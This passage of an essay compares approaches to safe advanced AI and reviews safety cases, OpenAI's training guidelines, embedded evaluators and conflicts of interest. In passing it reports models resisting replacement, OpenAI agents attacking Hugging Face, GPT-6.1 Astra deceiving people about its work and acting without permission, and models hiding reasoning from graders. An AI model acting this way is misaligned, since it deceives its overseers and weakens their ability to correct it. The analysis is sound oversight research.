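| Inner alignment | Poor: an agent that demands proof cannot approve all the future proofs of an equally strong successor (proof) | Doubtful: some language models resisted replacement when nobody had given them a goal (experiment) | Unclear: a theorem limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor (proof), but the size of that limit is a guess (opinion) |
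| Training competitiveness | Unclear: nobody has trained one (opinion) | Good: companies already train models that write plans (experiment) | Unclear: the method works on small problems (experiment), but its full cost is a guess (opinion) |
| Performance competitiveness | Good if it works, since it waits for nobody (opinion) | Mixed: human review has become a bottleneck at software companies (experiment) | Mixed: it could do research and check agents, but not act (opinion) |

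The entries marked "proof" are less decisive than they look. For instance, Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent that relies on probabilities. Hubinger mentions an argument by Paul Christiano that could count against Scientist AI. Some of the short programs that predict the data well may describe worlds whose inhabitants make good predictions on purpose, to influence what people do later. A perfect predictor that averages over such programs might give those inhabitants that influence. Hubinger considered it an open question whether this would happen in any system people could build.

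Converting the ratings into probabilities can show which entries matter most. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the design having met the criteria to its left.

| | Outer | Inner | Training | Performance | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving agent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Planning oracle | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| Scientist AI | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.096 |

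Scientist AI narrowly ranks first. If its chance of being affordable to train is 0.3 instead of 0.4, its total falls to 0.072 and the planning oracle ranks first. If the chance is 0.6, its total rises to 0.144. So the order of the top two depends on what a full-sized Scientist AI would cost, which is one of the entries based mostly on opinion. The self-improving agent is last by a wide margin, and both of its safety numbers would have to rise to about 0.45 for it to catch up.

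Multiplying the numbers also treats all failures as equally bad, but a design that fails on competitiveness wastes money, while a powerful system that fails on alignment could cause a catastrophe. On these figures, the planning oracle has an 80% chance of failing at least one of the alignment criteria, and Scientist AI has a 52% chance. A cautious person could reasonably prefer Scientist AI even if it were less likely to meet all four criteria.

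### Judging one system at a time

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. They begin with a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each.

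For example, a hospital might claim that at most one harmful plan a year will go ahead because of its planning tool. The tool proposes 2,000 plans a year, tests suggest that 1 in 200 is harmful, and the manager catches 90% of those, which leaves an expected one a year. An inspector can then question each part of this calculation. If the manager turns out to have time to read only half the plans, the expected number rises to 5.5 and the hospital's claim fails.

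Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that a developer could make about an advanced AI:

1. It is unable to cause a catastrophe.
2. It might be able to, but control measures would stop it.
3. It could cause one despite those measures, but it is trustworthy.
4. Credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

Supporters of tool AI rely mostly on the first two. The institute's plan for a Friendly agent needed the third, because nobody would be able to control the finished system. A company that trusted Scientist AI's assessment of a much more capable agent would be using the fourth.

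OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases for training in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep appearing and make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

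The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the guidelines. Developers should check that training tasks don't reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. A live monitor should alert a person and pause the run before a misbehaving agent does harm. Automatic graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide reasoning that looks harmful.

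OpenAI also wants staff to record their objections, and it wants the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve each run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called this far better than the existing practice. But he would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. He also doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues similarly find serious weaknesses in the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed.

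According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November and was training its leading models without live internet access. The company's own advisory group may review its safety decisions, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### What each method can settle

Comparing designs can't reveal differences in behavior between two models of the same kind, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The two models would get the same ratings on Hubinger's criteria, so only tests of the models themselves could tell them apart.

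A safety case also depends on how the model will be used. The same model might be safe enough to draft letters for a hospital but not to control its medicine pumps.

A safety case, however, usually comes after somebody has chosen the design. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning runs, so a company could follow all of them without asking whether a predictor with no such training would have been good enough. People can compare designs before anyone builds them, when changing direction is easiest. Such a comparison is also the only option for a system that would be too dangerous to test.

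Judging systems separately can hide a risk that builds up over time. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each with an acceptable safety case and an independent 2% chance of a serious undetected fault. The chance that at least one model has such a fault is 33%. Someone reviewing the models one at a time might approve them all, even if a person comparing approaches might object to the whole series.

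OpenAI has since proposed a rule that would apply across companies. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set threshold of capability. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln P(word | preceding text))

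A model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5, and one that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2.

This measure would apply to both tools and agents, since it depends on how well a model predicts rather than on what a scaffold lets it do. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

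### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei and Altman promised them in September 2026. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators who have expertise in testing leading models and are independent, which rules out holding shares in the company.

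The case for such access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in recommending it, but anyone can check when the attack happened.

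Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. For instance, if a company claims to monitor all its agents, an evaluator can look for an unmonitored one. This would fit well with a safety case, which already consists of such claims. Apollo also warns that the practice may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

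OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Accenture's independence is also in doubt. Anthropic is paying for its evaluation, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would probably fail.

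Even a fully independent evaluator with complete access may be unable to answer the important questions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that groups of agents add many more sources of variation.

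### When expert intuition deserves trust

When tests can't settle a choice, people have to rely on judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools, one emphasising the errors of expert intuition and the other its successes, but they found in their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they largely agreed. Intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn its regularities, which usually requires prompt and clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the intuition is correct.

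A nurse who guesses which patients will get worse can find out within hours whether she was right, and she sees thousands of patients over the years. Some work on AI safety offers similarly quick, repeated feedback. A person who tries to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions knows almost immediately whether the trick worked, and can try hundreds of variations in a week.

Choosing between approaches to superintelligence meets neither condition. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to learn from, and the first clear feedback on a bad choice might come too late to be useful. Experience with today's models helps only to the extent that more capable models behave the same way. An expert who finds a mathematical fault in AIXI doesn't need anyone to trust her intuition, but her success is little evidence that she can predict what companies will do with a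 safe design.

A survey of 111 AI experts, published by Severin Field in 2025, found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro's point that agents with very different goals tend to protect themselves. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

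One explanation is that many experts haven't considered the main arguments and would worry more if they did. Another is that people who already worry about AI read more about it. The survey can't distinguish between these, but either way a headcount of AI experts is a poor guide to which approach is safest, because many of them are experts in something other than safety.

### Could AI supply the expertise?

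If there are too few specialists, AI might do part of their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, the agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model and measured the results on several public safety tests. They also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

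The researchers measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, making more than 150 attempts in one of them. Working under the same rules, six experienced safety researchers proposed methods that closed 20% on average. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would rise to 94 with Claude's average result and to 68 with the researchers'.

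These figures exaggerate Claude's advantage somewhat, because the researchers compared the best method from each AI run with the average human proposal. The target model, Gemma-2-2B, was also small. But the best methods worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't help. These results are impressive for work that recently required specialists.

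The agents had the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought expertise requires. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum and a server that returned a score for each idea they submitted. No server can score a proposal to build a tool instead of an agent. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has a broader title than the paper. The paper's "well-characterized" is more accurate, because people had already identified all ten faults and built tests for them.

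Anthropic suggests that Claude might one day align its own more capable successors. Claude would then be much more than a research assistant, because people would depend on one AI's judgement about the next. Yudkowsky's objection to letting an AI choose the approach would also apply, because someone would still have to decide what counts as success. For now, automated researchers can help compare approaches by making experiments cheaper. For example, they could train many small predictors and check each one for unwanted goals.

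### Interests and other skills

AI companies are usually the first to judge their own approach, and they have the most to lose from an unfavourable answer. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

Suppose 80% of new models are safe enough to release. A company's own reviewers approve 95% of the safe models and, because delays are expensive, 60% of the unsafe ones. Independent reviewers approve 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones.

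| | Company's reviewers | Independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an approved model is safe | 86% | 95% |
| Chance that a rejected model is unsafe | 67% | 67% |

The company's approval adds little to the 80% anyone could have assumed beforehand, but its rejection is as informative as an independent one because it goes against the company's interest. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore better evidence about that model than its decision to release GPT-6 Astra was about the earlier one.

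Conflicts of interest can also affect what outsiders learn. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them.

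OpenAI has also broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. It was the third safety group the company had broken up. People take time to learn how tests fail, and some of that knowledge is lost when they move to other work.

Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that rules and laws are not enough without a culture of safety. If Robinson is right, anyone choosing an approach has to judge the organisation that will use it as well as the design. A tool that is safe with careful reviewers may be unsafe at a company that punishes reviewers for delays.

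Choosing between approaches takes skills that Yudkowsky's description of a Friendly AI programmer left out. A security engineer knows how an agent might escape from a sandbox, and a psychologist can predict how a tired reviewer will behave. An economist can estimate whether rivals will copy a safe design or undercut it. The hospital clerk who answers the telephone may be the person most likely to notice that a plan turns patients away. No single specialist is likely to know all this, so the choice needs a group whose members can challenge each other.

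Some of the choice isn't a matter of expertise. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned AI if its abilities went far beyond what humans can understand. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants society to decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. Suppose experts agreed that using only tools would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% but delay new medicines by five years. They could explain how they reached those numbers, but their training would give them no special authority to decide whether the delay was worth it.
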